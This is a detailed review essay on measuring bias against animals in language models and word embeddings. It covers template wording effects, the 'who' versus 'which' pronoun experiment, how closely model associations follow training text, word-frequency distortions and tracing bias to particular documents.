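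Deliberate rewording can also have large effects. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded template tests for gender bias while keeping roughly the same meaning. In one test, a smaller version of RoBERTa filled in the target X in sentences of the form "X is Y", where Y is a trait. They calculated what share of positive and negative traits leaned towards male words.

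| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| X is Y (original) | 22% | 21% |
| X was Y | 67% | 71% |
| X can be described as Y | 6% | 3% |
| Average of four rewordings | 53% | 55% |

The model links most traits to women with the original wording, but to men when the sentence is in the past tense. The measure exaggerates this instability somewhat because it counts only whether each trait's score is positive or negative. If many scores are close to zero, a small shift can change the sign of all of them. Takeshita and colleagues subtract the average ratio before choosing words, which corrects for a uniform shift but not for rewording that affects some words more than others. The example of "eagle" and "elephant" suggests that rewording can have such uneven effects.

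A second study, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), is even more directly relevant to the object sentences. It compared supposedly neutral templates, including ones that begin "This is the", "That is the" and "It is the". For each template, the researchers calculated gender bias scores for random sets of professions, then checked whether different templates ranked the sets in the same order. The rankings often correlated very weakly, and sometimes negatively. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation.

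Takeshita and colleagues treat three very similar openings as interchangeable and average over them. Averaging is better than relying on one sentence, but one sentence can still dominate the average. If "slaughtered" had a probability of 0.06 in one object sentence and almost none in the other five, its average would still be 0.01. The paper does not give results for each sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether the six give similar results.

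The version of the model also matters. The 2021 paper used an "uncased" BERT, which ignores capital letters. The object sentences made words such as "fact", "possibility" and "rule" more likely, and no word for slaughter was among the top 15. In the 2022 paper, the same group gave the same sentences to the cased version and found "slaughtered" for six names, which is the best-known finding about BERT. The two papers also differ in how they select and group the results, so capital letters may not fully explain the difference.

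Other researchers have looked for alternatives to templates. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) argues that hiding words adds noise to bias scores and proposes scoring complete sentences instead. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) found that results for GPT-2, an early text-writing model, were very sensitive to the design of the templates, and recommends using sentences written by people. Takeshita and colleagues used such sentences in the second half of their study to test the choice between "who" and "which".

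Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though seemingly less so. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), five equivalent wordings moved the bias scores of eight models by 5 to 14 percentage points. Trying three wordings changed 10.5 per cent of individual outcomes, but repeating the same prompt three times also changed 6.3 per cent, so some of the variation is random. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social bias in English and Bangla, found that GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Every score for every model was still in the direction of the stereotype. The form of a question can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places by the intelligence of their inhabitants, and when the researchers reversed the rating scale, the share of refusals rose from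 10 to 61 per cent.

These studies suggest that the direction of a template result is more reliable than its size, and that even the direction is reliable only when several wordings produce it. The link between farmed animals and slaughter or processing partly meets that standard, since it appears in both BERT and RoBERTa with different words and covers animals whose names do not also mean meat. The order of the words in each top five does not meet it, and neither do single odd predictions such as "ripe" for cats. Running the eight sentences separately, with "an" where needed and a few rewordings such as "was" for "is", would show how much of the farmed-animal pattern depends on the template.

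## "Who" or "which": the experiment on relative pronouns

In the second half of their 2022 study, Takeshita and colleagues reversed the template experiment. They took sentences about animals from published books, hid the relative pronoun (the "who" in "the dog who barked") and recorded which pronoun the models predicted. They expected the models to lean towards "which" or "that" for farmed animals and to predict "who" more often for dogs and cats. All four models did lean towards "which" or "that" for chickens and turkeys. But BERT and RoBERTa leaned the same way for dogs and cats, and pigs and sheep came out closer to "who" than dogs or cats did.

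### The case against "which"

The experiment rests on Dunayer's claim that "which" and "that" are speciesist words when they refer to an animal. In *English and Speciesism*, Dunayer (2003) points out that people use "who" for a brain-dead human but "that" or "which" for a conscious pig, which shows that the choice of pronoun follows species rather than consciousness. In *On Speciesist Language*, she recommends "who" for any conscious animal and suggests adding "[sic]" when quoting a writer who uses "which". She also argues that such words encourage people to think that only human experience matters. In *The Cow Who…*, Singer groups the use of "who" for animals with earlier reforms of sexist and racist language. He also connects it with the law, since most legal systems treat animals as property, like tables and chairs.

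Dunayer claims that "which" puts animals in the same class as objects, and that this makes people treat animals worse. The second claim needs evidence about people's behaviour, which neither of her essays provides.

### The case that "which" is ordinary grammar

The opposing view is that writers use "which" for animals because English grammar requires it. Many follow an explicit rule. Dillon, Jacobs and Chau (2024), in *Towards More Inclusive Practices in Applied Linguistics*, quote the current American Psychological Association manual, which reserves "who" for human beings and prescribes "that" or "which" for rats and chimpanzees, so a psychologist who follows it reveals nothing about her view of rats. Of the 35 journal editors who answered the relevant question in their survey, 22 did not use "who" for animals in their own writing, though only six of the 35 knew of the manual's rule.

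Some other rule books differ from the manual. In *Elephants Who Marry Mice are Very Unusual*, Gilquin and Jacobs (2006) checked 45 authorities and found that 20 allowed "who" for at least some animals.

| Type of authority | Number checked | Number that allow "who" |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and one encyclopaedia | 10 | 5 |
| Grammars | 13 | 5 |
| Publication manuals | 9 | 1 |
| Newspapers and news agencies | 13 | 9 |

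Newspapers usually choose between "who" and "which" according to whether the animal has a name or a known sex, so the Associated Press would write "the cat, which was scared" but "Susie the cat, who was scared". The Times of London said that it never used "who" for animals because it did not "elevate animals to the level of humans". That reply counts against the view that the choice is purely grammatical, since the newspaper justified its rule by ranking humans above animals. The primatologist Jane Goodall's experience also counts against it. In the early 1960s a journal editor changed every "who" in her first paper on chimpanzees to "which", and she changed them all back. In 2021 she and about 80 others asked the Associated Press to adopt "who" for individual animals, and Language Hat's blog post *Animals Who* returned to the question after her death.

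In other English usage, however, pronouns are a poor guide to how much speakers value something. Gupta (2006) notes in *Foxes, Hounds, and Horses* that people sometimes call a very small baby "it" and a ship "she", and nobody concludes that they value the ship more. "That" is even less informative than "which", because it can refer to anything, including a person ("the girl that I marry"). In spoken British English, "people that" occurs about 96 times per million words, against 139 for "people who", according to the *Response to Viewpoint article ‘Applied Linguistics, Language Guidelines and Ethical Practices’*, a linguist's reply to a proposal to use "who" for all animals. The linguist has some sympathy with the proposal but leaves open whether it would improve animals' lives.

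"Who" is also not a reliable sign of kindness. In 100 million words of British English, Gilquin and Jacobs found 738 cases of "who" or "whom" for an animal. In more than 60 per cent of them, the animal was given a name, a personality or some other human-like feature. But they also found "who" in a sentence about flies that had to be "slaughtered on a regular basis", and in a report on animals that had undergone experimental surgery. In the sample Gupta read closely from websites about the British ban on foxhunting, supporters of hunting used "who" for foxes in 15 of 21 cases, opponents in 5 of 10 and neutral writers in none of 9. With so few cases, the gap between supporters and opponents could easily be due to chance. Still, the sample shows that people can call a fox "who" and want to go on hunting it. Gupta suggests that supporters described the fox as a clever opponent to make the hunt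 look worthier.

Only one of these studies, Dillon and Pang's *Deer Who Are Distant* (2017), tested how the pronoun affects readers. It showed 83 students phrases such as "deer who are" or "deer that are", followed by two human traits, and timed how quickly they chose the more suitable one. When the phrase described people, "that" slowed the answers by about 18 milliseconds. When it described animals, with or without names, the pronoun made no significant difference. This is some evidence for the grammatical view, but the experiment tested choices between words such as "nervous" and "distant", not decisions about how to treat animals.

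In a related set of experiments, *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont (2023) asked roughly 1,400 British adults for their impressions of someone who wrote about farm animals in speciesist or non-speciesist words. Replacing euphemisms, such as "meat" with "flesh", had the strongest effect, and replacing "it" with "she" had the weakest. According to *How Do People Feel About Non-Speciesist Language?*, a summary by the animal advocacy group Faunalytics, meat-eaters were neutral about speakers who replaced "it" with "she". Meat-eaters therefore seem to hear little moral content in the pronoun.

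Together, the studies support a position between the two views. The choice of pronoun carries some information, because names, known sex and closeness all make "who" more likely. But the choice is too loosely tied to moral concern for a single "which" to show prejudice. A model that predicts "which" for chickens has therefore learned a convention that is partly grammar and partly attitude.

### Hiding the pronoun in sentences from books

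Takeshita and colleagues took their sentences from Books3, a collection of about 100 gigabytes of published books. The books in the models' training text were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen these sentences.

The researchers used the same 46 names as in the template experiment. They ran the books through CoreNLP, a parser from Stanford University, to find pronouns that referred to those names. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, which here included identifying the noun each pronoun described. In "the owner of the dog who barked", for example, "who" could refer to the owner or the dog. The parser found about 184,000 cases of "that", "which", "who", "whose" and "whom" attached to one of the names.

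A native speaker of English then checked 50 of the sentences, ten for each pronoun. The parser had made three mistakes, one with "who" and two with "whom". Takeshita and colleagues conclude that its precision is relatively high, but ten sentences per pronoun is a weak test. A parser that was wrong about "which" a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all ten right. The check also covers only the sentences that the parser found, not those it missed, and the researchers say it may miss "who" more often than "which" when the noun is an animal.

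All three mistakes were in sentences with human pronouns, and such mistakes could distort the results. When "who" refers to the dog's owner, the model will usually predict it, so the sentence makes the model seem more likely to use "who" for a dog than it is.

### The bias formula

With the pronoun hidden, the model gives a probability to each of the five candidates. Takeshita and colleagues take the more probable of the two object pronouns and the most probable of the three human ones:

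p_object = max(p_that, p_which)

p_human = max(p_who, p_whose, p_whom)

Suppose a book contains "the dog who slept by the stove", and the model gives "that" a probability of 0.45, "who" 0.40, "which" 0.10 and the other two pronouns almost nothing. Then p_object is 0.45 and p_human is 0.40. The researchers count this as an error because p_object is higher even though the book uses a human pronoun.

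For each animal, let H be the set of sentences in which the author used a human pronoun and O the set with an object pronoun. The bias is

bias = (errors in H / number of sentences in H) − (errors in O / number of sentences in O)

An error in H is a sentence where p_object is larger than p_human, and an error in O is the reverse. If a model makes 40 errors in 100 "who" sentences and 20 errors in 200 "which" sentences, the bias is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A model that always chose "that" or "which" would score 1, and one that always chose a human pronoun would score −1.

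Dividing by the size of each set keeps the more common kind of sentence from dominating the score. But because the score is a difference, it doesn't show how accurate the model was. A score of 0.30 could also come from error rates of 0.65 and 0.35. A score of zero means only that the two rates are equal, so a model that guessed with even odds on every sentence would score about zero.

An error count also ignores how strongly the model prefers one kind of pronoun. In the example, the two kinds had nearly equal probabilities, but the sentence would have counted the same if the model had been certain. Taking the largest probability in each group can reverse the overall preference. If "that" has a probability of 0.35, "which" 0.20 and "who" 0.40, the formula records a human pronoun, although the object pronouns total 0.55.

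"Error" is misleading here too, because "the dog that slept by the stove" is good English, and the model has only predicted a different pronoun from the one the author used. About four in five of the object pronouns in the Books3 sentences are "that", which people also use for one another, so most of the supposed object language is the weakest evidence of how a writer sees the animal. Gupta left "that" out of her study. A score based only on "who" and "which" would have tested Dunayer's claim more cleanly.

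"Whose" causes a smaller problem in the other direction. Writers use it for things as well as people ("a house whose roof leaks"), and neither object pronoun can replace it. In "a chicken ___ feathers were wet", a model that guesses "whose" is following the grammar, but the formula counts that guess as treating the chicken as a person.

### Chickens, dogs and pigs

The paper presents the scores as bar charts sorted by size, without error estimates or separate error rates for the two kinds of sentence. The table below gives the positions of 12 names in that order. The name at position 1 leans furthest towards "who", and the name at position 46 leans furthest towards "which" or "that".

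| Name | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| monkey | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| pig | 16 | 17 | 25 | 16 |
| sheep | 20 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| cat | 26 | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| dog | 33 | 35 | 12 | 8 |
| cow | 35 | 34 | 16 | 23 |
| horse | 41 | 38 | 26 | 26 |
| turkey | 37 | 31 | 38 | 42 |
| chicken | 38 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| deer | 46 | 46 | 33 | 36 |
| fly | 45 | 45 | 44 | 46 |

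As the researchers expected, "human" has a negative score in every model, and "chicken" and "turkey" have positive scores. "Dog" and "cat" also have positive scores in BERT and RoBERTa. DistilBERT and ALBERT lean towards "who" for both, but also for pigs and sheep, and DistilBERT does so for cows and ducks too. None of the four models separates farmed from companion animals.

The order looks more like a scale running from humans and monkeys down to flies. Gupta describes such a scale in English usage, with humans above other animals. The reply to the "who" proposal likewise reports that writers use "who" mostly for larger mammals and some birds, and not for insects. The horse's low position also has a parallel in Gupta's web search, where "who" made up 76 per cent of the cases for "dog" but only 41 per cent for "horse". She remarks that hunting texts treat the horse as little more personal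 than a motorbike. Deer do not fit the scale, since they are large mammals but come last in two models. In the terms of the opening section, the results are closer to anthropocentric speciesism than to pet speciesism.

Pigs rank above dogs in BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because writers use "who" for the two animals in different kinds of sentence rather than because the models treat pigs as more like persons. Many owners write "who" for a dog in ordinary sentences, where nothing else indicates which pronoun to expect. If writers use "who" for pigs mainly in stories where the pig has a name and talks, the rest of the sentence makes "who" easy to predict. Gilquin and Jacobs found an extreme case of this in their data, where one novel about an eagle supplied 16 of the 18 examples of "eagle who".

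The effect could be large. Suppose a model misses "who" in 10 per cent of sentences with strong human-like clues and 60 per cent of sentences without them, regardless of the animal.

| | "Who" sentences with clues | "Who" sentences without clues | Errors in H | Errors in O | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Pig | 90% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 0.05 |

The model treats both animals identically in identical sentences, but the dog's score is five times as high because the two animals appear in different sentences. Takeshita and colleagues could have ruled out this effect by using the same sentences for every animal, so that "the dog ___ slept by the stove" also appeared with "pig" and "chicken".

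### Persians, Newfoundlands and other names

Takeshita and colleagues suggest that "dog" and "cat" are associated with "that" and "which" because they are general names that do not stand for particular individuals. By contrast, the breed names "persian" and "newfoundland" have negative scores in all four models, meaning the models lean towards "who".

The results for the two smaller models contradict this. In DistilBERT, "cat" and "dog" rank 11th and 12th, while "persian" ranks 22nd and "newfoundland" 28th. In ALBERT, the general names rank 2nd and 8th and the breeds 17th and 22nd. If more specific names led to "who", the breeds should have ranked above the general names in these models too.

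A simpler explanation for "persian" is that "who" is the correct pronoun for a person from Persia, and books mention Persian people far more often than Persian cats. The template experiment had already shown that the models treated the word as referring to a person. When the sentence used "she" or "he", RoBERTa completed it for "persian" with "writer", "novelist" and "physicist", and DistilBERT completed it with "actress", "nurse" and "wrestler".

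The problem is clear in RoBERTa's ranking, where the five names closest to "human" are "persian", "molly", "newfoundland", "bombay" and "robin". One is also a nationality, two are also first names and two are also places. Surnames may have raised other animals in the rankings. "Fox" ranks third in BERT, and Gupta warns that Fox is a common surname and distorts searches for "fox who".

"Newfoundland" is harder to explain, because a place normally takes "which". DistilBERT clearly treats it as a place, since its words for the object sentences include "populated" and "inhabited". The parser may have attached the pronoun to the wrong noun. In "fishermen from Newfoundland who sailed south", "who" refers to the fishermen, but a parser could link it to the nearer word. It could make the same mistake with "Bombay". Checking a few dozen of these sentences by hand would settle the question. This would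 not take long, since "bombay", "newfoundland", "molly" and "persian" are among the five names with the fewest pronouns in Books3, which also makes their scores among the least reliable.

The other animals on the list partly support this idea. In all four models, eagles, falcons, swans, ducks and penguins are closer to "who" than the general word "bird" is. However, in the two smaller models, chickens and turkeys are closer to "which" than "bird" is, so a more specific name does not always bring an animal closer to "who".

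Even the results for birds support only part of the explanation, because "specific" can mean either a narrower kind of animal or a particular individual. "Newfoundland" is specific in the first sense, but "a newfoundland" need not be any particular dog, just as "an eagle" need not be any particular eagle. The newspapers' rules depend on the individual animal's name or sex. A better test would compare "dog" in the same sentences with breeds such as "poodle" and "beagle", which are neither nationalities nor places. Adding a name, as in "Rover, the dog ___ barked", would separately test whether the models respond to an individual.

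## Whether the associations mirror the training text

BERT links "pig" with "slaughtered", probably because people write about slaughtering pigs. The model mirrors its training text if the text contains this pattern and the model reproduces it at about the same strength. A model could also exaggerate the pattern, turning a small difference in the text into a large one in its predictions. Engineers should be able to remove a copied pattern by changing the text, but that might not be enough to remove an exaggerated one.

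There is good evidence that English text refers to animals and humans differently, and fair evidence that the models reproduce part of the difference. There is very little evidence that they strengthen it.

### Words for killing animals

Linguists studied how people write about killing animals before anyone looked for similar patterns in language models. Jepson (2008), in *A Linguistic Analysis of Discourse on the Killing of Nonhuman Animals*, compared 810 examples of verbs for killing animals with 777 examples of verbs for killing people, all from North American English. The verbs for killing people are specific. "Execute" implies that a state killed someone as a punishment, and "murder" implies that the killing was deliberate and illegal. The verbs for killing animals are vaguer, and most come from other uses, as with "put to sleep" and "destroy". The exception is "slaughter", which basically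 means killing animals for meat and other products and implies brutality only when writers apply it to people.

"Slaughtered" is the plain English word for what happens to pigs. For dogs, the usual expressions are "put to sleep" and "put down", which cannot fill a blank that holds a single token. This may partly explain why no word for killing appears among BERT's top five predictions for "dog". The template experiment would miss a link between dogs and being put down, however often the training text mentioned it.

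Jepson collected her examples over two years from the media, conversations and web searches, so her totals do not show how common each usage is. Franklin (2025), in *Whodunit?*, calls this approach unsystematic and impossible to replicate. Her own study covers 1,682 uses of 14 verbs for killing in a fixed collection of 8.7 million words about animals, compiled by Sealey and Pak. For each use, she counted the clause boundaries between the verb and the nearest words that identify the killer or the victim. If someone writes that they took a cat to the vet and "they put him down", the vet is one clause away from the verb. A sentence giving only the number of pigs slaughtered each year identifies no killer. Animal victims were more likely than other victims to be far from the verb. In her 2020 doctoral thesis, *Acts of killing, acts of meaning*, Franklin had analysed 15 verbs for killing and concluded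 that the English vocabulary is itself anthropocentric.

Word embeddings are poorly suited to recording this kind of distance because they learn from words that occur within a short window. If a writer mentions pigs and describes the killing three clauses later, the program may never count "pig" and "slaughtered" together. The distancing Franklin describes would then weaken the association between them.

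The Sealey and Pak collection also differs greatly from the models' training text. The collection is 66 per cent journal articles, 5 per cent news and 1 per cent food websites, whereas BERT was trained on Wikipedia and unpublished books. The direct check would be to count how often "slaughtered" describes pigs and how often dogs in BERT's training text. Takeshita and colleagues report no such count for any of the words in their template experiment.

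### Pronouns in the training text

They used the same parser as in their pronoun experiment to count how often "that", "which", "who", "whose" and "whom" referred to each of the 46 names. They did this in Books3, the source of their test sentences, and in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, the two corpora used to train BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. The table, calculated from their totals, separates "human" from the 45 animal names.

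| Text | Object pronouns for each human pronoun (animals) | Share of human pronouns (animals) | Share of human pronouns ("human") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 2.9 | 26% | 82% |
| Wikipedia | 2.2 | 32% | 81% |
| BookCorpus | 2.0 | 34% | 82% |

Writers use "who", "whose" or "whom" about 80% of the time for "human", but a quarter to a third of the time for animals. This gap appears in all three corpora, so the text contains an anthropocentric pattern.

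However, most of the object pronouns are "that", which writers also use for people. If we compare only "who" and "which", the two are equally common for animals in Wikipedia, while "who" is 1.4 times as common as "which" in Books3 and 2.1 times as common in BookCorpus. The claim that writers mostly refer to animals as objects therefore depends on counting "that" as an object pronoun.

The parser may also have missed some cases of "who", and the researchers did not measure how many. If it found every object pronoun in Wikipedia but only half of the human ones, the true ratio would be 1.1 instead of 2.2. The share for "human" suggests that the parser had no general difficulty with "who", but it could still do worse when the noun is an animal.

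The counts contain less evidence of pet speciesism. For dogs and cats, human pronouns are about as common as object pronouns in all three corpora, so these animals get "who" more often than the average animal on the list. But that average includes moths, snails and fish. Comparing pets with farmed animals would require a total for farmed animals, and the paper only charts the counts for each name.

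### How closely the models follow the text

To test whether the models reproduce the pattern, Takeshita and colleagues compared the frequency of object pronouns for each name in Wikipedia and BookCorpus with the model's bias score for that name. The score is higher when the model wrongly prefers "that" or "which" more often than it wrongly prefers "who". The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one number that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

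| Model | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Variation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 59% | 41% |
| RoBERTa | 0.55 | 30% | 70% |
| DistilBERT | 0.81 | 66% | 34% |
| ALBERT | 0.74 | 55% | 45% |

The researchers attribute RoBERTa's lower correlation to the news, web pages and stories in its training text, which their counts leave out. This is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference. With 46 names, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.31 to 0.72 for RoBERTa and 0.62 to 0.87 for BERT. Including "human" may also raise all four correlations, because it is far from the other names on both measures.

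The unexplained variation could come from the data or the parser rather than the models. Some names appear in few sentences, the parser makes mistakes, and the Books3 sentences differ from the training text in style and subject.

A correlation of this kind is also what we should expect from any good predictor of hidden words. A program that has learned how often each pronoun follows each name will combine that knowledge with clues from the rest of the sentence:

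odds of an object pronoun = odds for that name in the text × strength of the clues in the sentence

Suppose writers use object pronouns nine times as often as human ones for "fish", but equally often for "dog", and the other words in a sentence multiply the odds of a human pronoun by four. For "fish", the odds are then 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of "that" or "which". For "dog" they are 1 × 1/4, so the program predicts "who". Predicting different pronouns from the same clues gives the program the fewest mistakes overall. The same would happen with "ship" and "sailor". The correlations are evidence that the models learned how English pronouns are distributed, and explaining them doesn't require anything specific to the treatment of animals.

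For word embeddings, the closest evidence comes from research on gender. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) calculated WEAT scores from GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of New York Times articles, and again from a table of how often words occur together. Across 2,000 randomly generated sets of words, the scores from the table accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation in the scores from the vectors, so embeddings follow the counts in the text closely, though not exactly. The agreement across seven models in the study of moral concern and value also suggests that the associations mirror the text, since a quirk of one program could not have produced it.

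### Books from the 1830s to the 1990s

If embeddings follow the text, their associations should change as writing changes. Leach and colleagues tested this in their later study of historical books, using existing skip-gram vectors trained on Google Books for each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s. Google Books holds about 6 per cent of all books ever published. The researchers scored 84 words for people, animals and the environment by how much closer each was to words for concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", than to words for indifference.

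The scores rose slightly over the period, with a standardised slope of 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). This is the slope for all 84 words together. The article gives no separate slope for the 14 animal words, so the "growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment" in its title is better supported for the whole list than for animals. What it does report for animals is an average across all decades:

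| Group | Average concern score |
|---|---|
| Family members | 1.48 |
| Allies, colleagues and other members of one's own group | 0.80 |
| Animals | 0.62 |
| Marginalised people | 0.29 |
| The environment | 0.26 |
| Strangers, rivals and other outsiders | -0.49 |

The animal list includes "chicken", "cow" and "pig" but only one common pet, "dog", along with "shark", "lion" and the word "animal" itself. It therefore doesn't help determine whether the gap between farmed and companion animals grew or shrank.

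### Whether the models strengthen the pattern

The correlations between pronoun counts and bias scores cannot show whether a model strengthens the associations in its training text, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose object pronouns make up 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the cases for three animals. One model gives these pronouns average probabilities of 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and another gives them 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Both models correlate perfectly with the text, although the second doubles the gaps between the animals.

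The argument that models strengthen associations in their training text rests on the template experiment. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT were trained on the same two corpora but predicted different words for the same animals. BERT often predicted sexual swearwords, while the smaller DistilBERT and ALBERT repeated the same few words for many animals. Takeshita and colleagues argue that the shared text cannot explain these differences and conclude that the main cause is probably "overamplification", in which a model exaggerates small differences in its data.

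BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT learned from the same text but give different results, so at most one of them can match the text exactly. The others may exaggerate its patterns or weaken them. DistilBERT seems to weaken them. "Endemic" is among its top five words for 39 of the 46 animal names, including "chicken", "cow" and "pig", compared with 19 names for BERT and none for ALBERT. The word probably comes from Wikipedia, where articles often describe a species as endemic to a region, but writers don't describe farmed pigs that way. DistilBERT apparently applies a word used for wildlife to most of the animals, which blurs the distinction between farmed animals and others.

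Several other causes could also make the models differ:

- **Design.** The three models differ in size and structure, and DistilBERT learned partly by imitating BERT.
- **Vocabulary.** A model can fill the blank only with words that it stores as single tokens. ALBERT's predictions are all in lower case, while BERT's include "Ninja" and "Cinderella", so the two choose from different lists.
- **Ranking by ratio.** Suppose two models both give "dried" a probability of 0.0002 in object sentences. In human sentences, one gives it 0.0000005 and the other 0.000005. The ratio is 400 in one model and 40 in the other, so the word could lead one list and be missing from the other because of a difference of less than five in a million.
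- **Chance.** Training begins from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different models. In the New York Times experiment, repeated runs gave an average gender effect of 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12. In a smaller corpus, the Simple English Wikipedia, one effect averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so some runs would have reversed its direction.

One result hints that BERT strengthens associations in its training text. That text uses human and object pronouns about equally for dogs and cats, yet BERT favours "that" and "which" for both. But the test sentences came from other books, and the bias score counts only which kind of pronoun the model favours, not how strongly, so it can exaggerate a slight preference that the model has copied accurately.

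A proper test would compare the size of a gap in the model with its size in the training text. For "slaughtered", one could calculate

strengthening = log [P_model(pig) / P_model(dog)] / log [P_text(pig) / P_text(dog)]

where P(pig) is the probability of "slaughtered" in a sentence about a pig. A result of 1 means copying, a higher result means strengthening, and a result between 0 and 1 means weakening. If "slaughtered" fills 8 in 1,000 such gaps for pigs in the text and 2 in 1,000 for dogs, the ratio in the text is 4. A model with probabilities of 0.016 and 0.001 has a ratio of 16, and log 16 / log 4 is 2, so it has doubled the gap on a logarithmic scale.

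To find the cause, researchers would train each type of model several times on the same text with the same vocabulary. They could also edit the text to set the ratio, then check whether the models consistently exceed it. Wikipedia and BookCorpus are small enough by current standards to make this affordable.

Newer models continue training after they have learned to predict text, and this later training can also strengthen a pattern. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked versions of the open model Olmo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted a choice as biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65 per cent of 30 attempts. The share of biased choices was 17.8 per cent after the first stage of training, 35.8 per cent after the model learned from example conversations and 51.5 per cent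 after the last stage. Most of the added bias disappeared when the researchers put the question in a different setting. Part of the first increase may come from the question format, which differed for the earliest version.

The experiment suggests that later training can make a model's answers more uniform. But a preference for monarch butterflies has little to do with moral worth, and the researchers did not compare the answers with how often the training text mentions each butterfly.

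The way a program picks its words can have a similar effect. Vo and colleagues used a "temperature" of 0.6, which makes probable words even more likely to be chosen. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, it will produce the first about 80 per cent of the time at this setting. A model could learn a pattern accurately from its training text and still exaggerate it in what it writes.

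### Scores that follow word frequency

An embedding score distorted by word frequency does mirror the training text, but it mirrors the wrong property of it.

Companion animals are mentioned more often than farmed animals. In the Wikipedia counts of Takeshita and colleagues, "dog" occurs 127,775 times and "cat" 83,038 times, while "chicken" occurs 34,231 times, "pig" 25,273 and "cow" 22,563. Valentini and colleagues found that in GloVe, frequent words tend to move towards the more frequent of two attribute words, and rare words towards the rarer one. If "love" is more common than "hate" in the corpus, "dog" could end up closer to "love" than "pig" does, even if writers were equally fond of both animals.

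Valentini and colleagues explain how this happens in skip-gram. During training, a frequent word appears near many different words, and each of these neighbours adjusts its vector. Shuffling the text made the neighbours random, so the vectors of common words were shaped almost entirely by frequency and became similar. Rare words had a narrower range of neighbours, which probably made their vectors noisier and kept them further apart. The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of program and settings that the researchers tried on the shuffled text, and it remained when they replaced cosine similarity with ordinary distance. A researcher studying animals therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing better settings.

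Controlling for other plausible causes may not help either. When van Loon and colleagues studied US cities, the link between embedding scores and implicit racial bias fell only from 0.23 to 0.22 after they accounted for poverty, education, population and region. It disappeared only when they accounted for how often the names occurred. A study of animals would likewise need to count how often the animal words occur, and could not use data on pet ownership or meat consumption instead.

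Word frequency may also explain part of the rise in concern in historical books. The trend remained after Leach and colleagues controlled for how often the names of people and animals occurred. They did not control for the frequency of the words for concern, although they cite research showing that "care" became more common in books over recent decades. In skip-gram vectors like theirs, frequent words move closer to an attribute word as it becomes more common. This could raise the scores of family members, animals and rivers together, which is roughly what the researchers found. It would not easily explain why the scores of marginalised people rose faster than those of family members and allies, so frequency probably doesn't account for the whole rise.

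### Tracing an association to particular documents

The most direct way to find where an association comes from is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes. Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution to a bias score B as

contribution = B(vectors from the full text) − B(vectors from the text without the document)

Retraining once for each of more than a million newspaper articles would take far too long, so the method estimates the result. It subtracts one article's word-pair counts from GloVe's table and calculates how far this would move the vectors of the words in the WEAT, treating everything else in the model as fixed. It then recalculates the WEAT score with the moved vectors.

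To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of articles and retrained the model several times. They used sets because removing a single article usually has a smaller effect than the random variation between training runs. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual changes. Most articles had almost no effect on the link between men and science, but removing the most influential 0.07 per cent reversed it. Many of the articles that strengthened the link described the work of male scientists, including several obituaries. One article that weakened it was about the obstacles women face in astronomy.

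Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a simple search for articles that mention both men and science would have missed them. The embeddings of rare words also shifted much more easily than those of common words, so a few articles could change the whole score by moving "astronomy" or "hers".

None of the three groups that measured bias against animals traced it in this way. Tracing it could show whether "pig" gets its low value score from recipes, market reports, news of swine fever or insults, which would call for very different interpretations. It would also show how much the results depend on a few documents, a real possibility because the word lists include rare words such as "hog" and "unaffectionate".

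Researchers have since extended the approach to other models. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) adapts it to Word2Vec and to bias tests that differ from the task the model was trained on. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) covers models that write text. Its method adjusts one version of a model to make a given output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training examples whose fit differs most between the two. The results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch.

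Tracing a biased choice back to the training data may not lead to an identifiable source. Vo and colleagues searched the example conversations used to train Olmo 3 for the origins of 1,590 biased choices and found a clear single source for only a small fraction. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. This is a serious risk with animals, since both campaigners and the meat industry would have an interest in what gets blamed.

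### Attitudes and what writers find worth saying

Even a model that copied its training text perfectly would not necessarily reflect what people think of animals. Writers leave out what they consider obvious or uninteresting, so how often a text mentions an animal can reflect their interest in it much better than its numbers. People slaughter many times more chickens every year than there are dogs in the world, yet "dog" occurs almost four times as often as "chicken" in Wikipedia.

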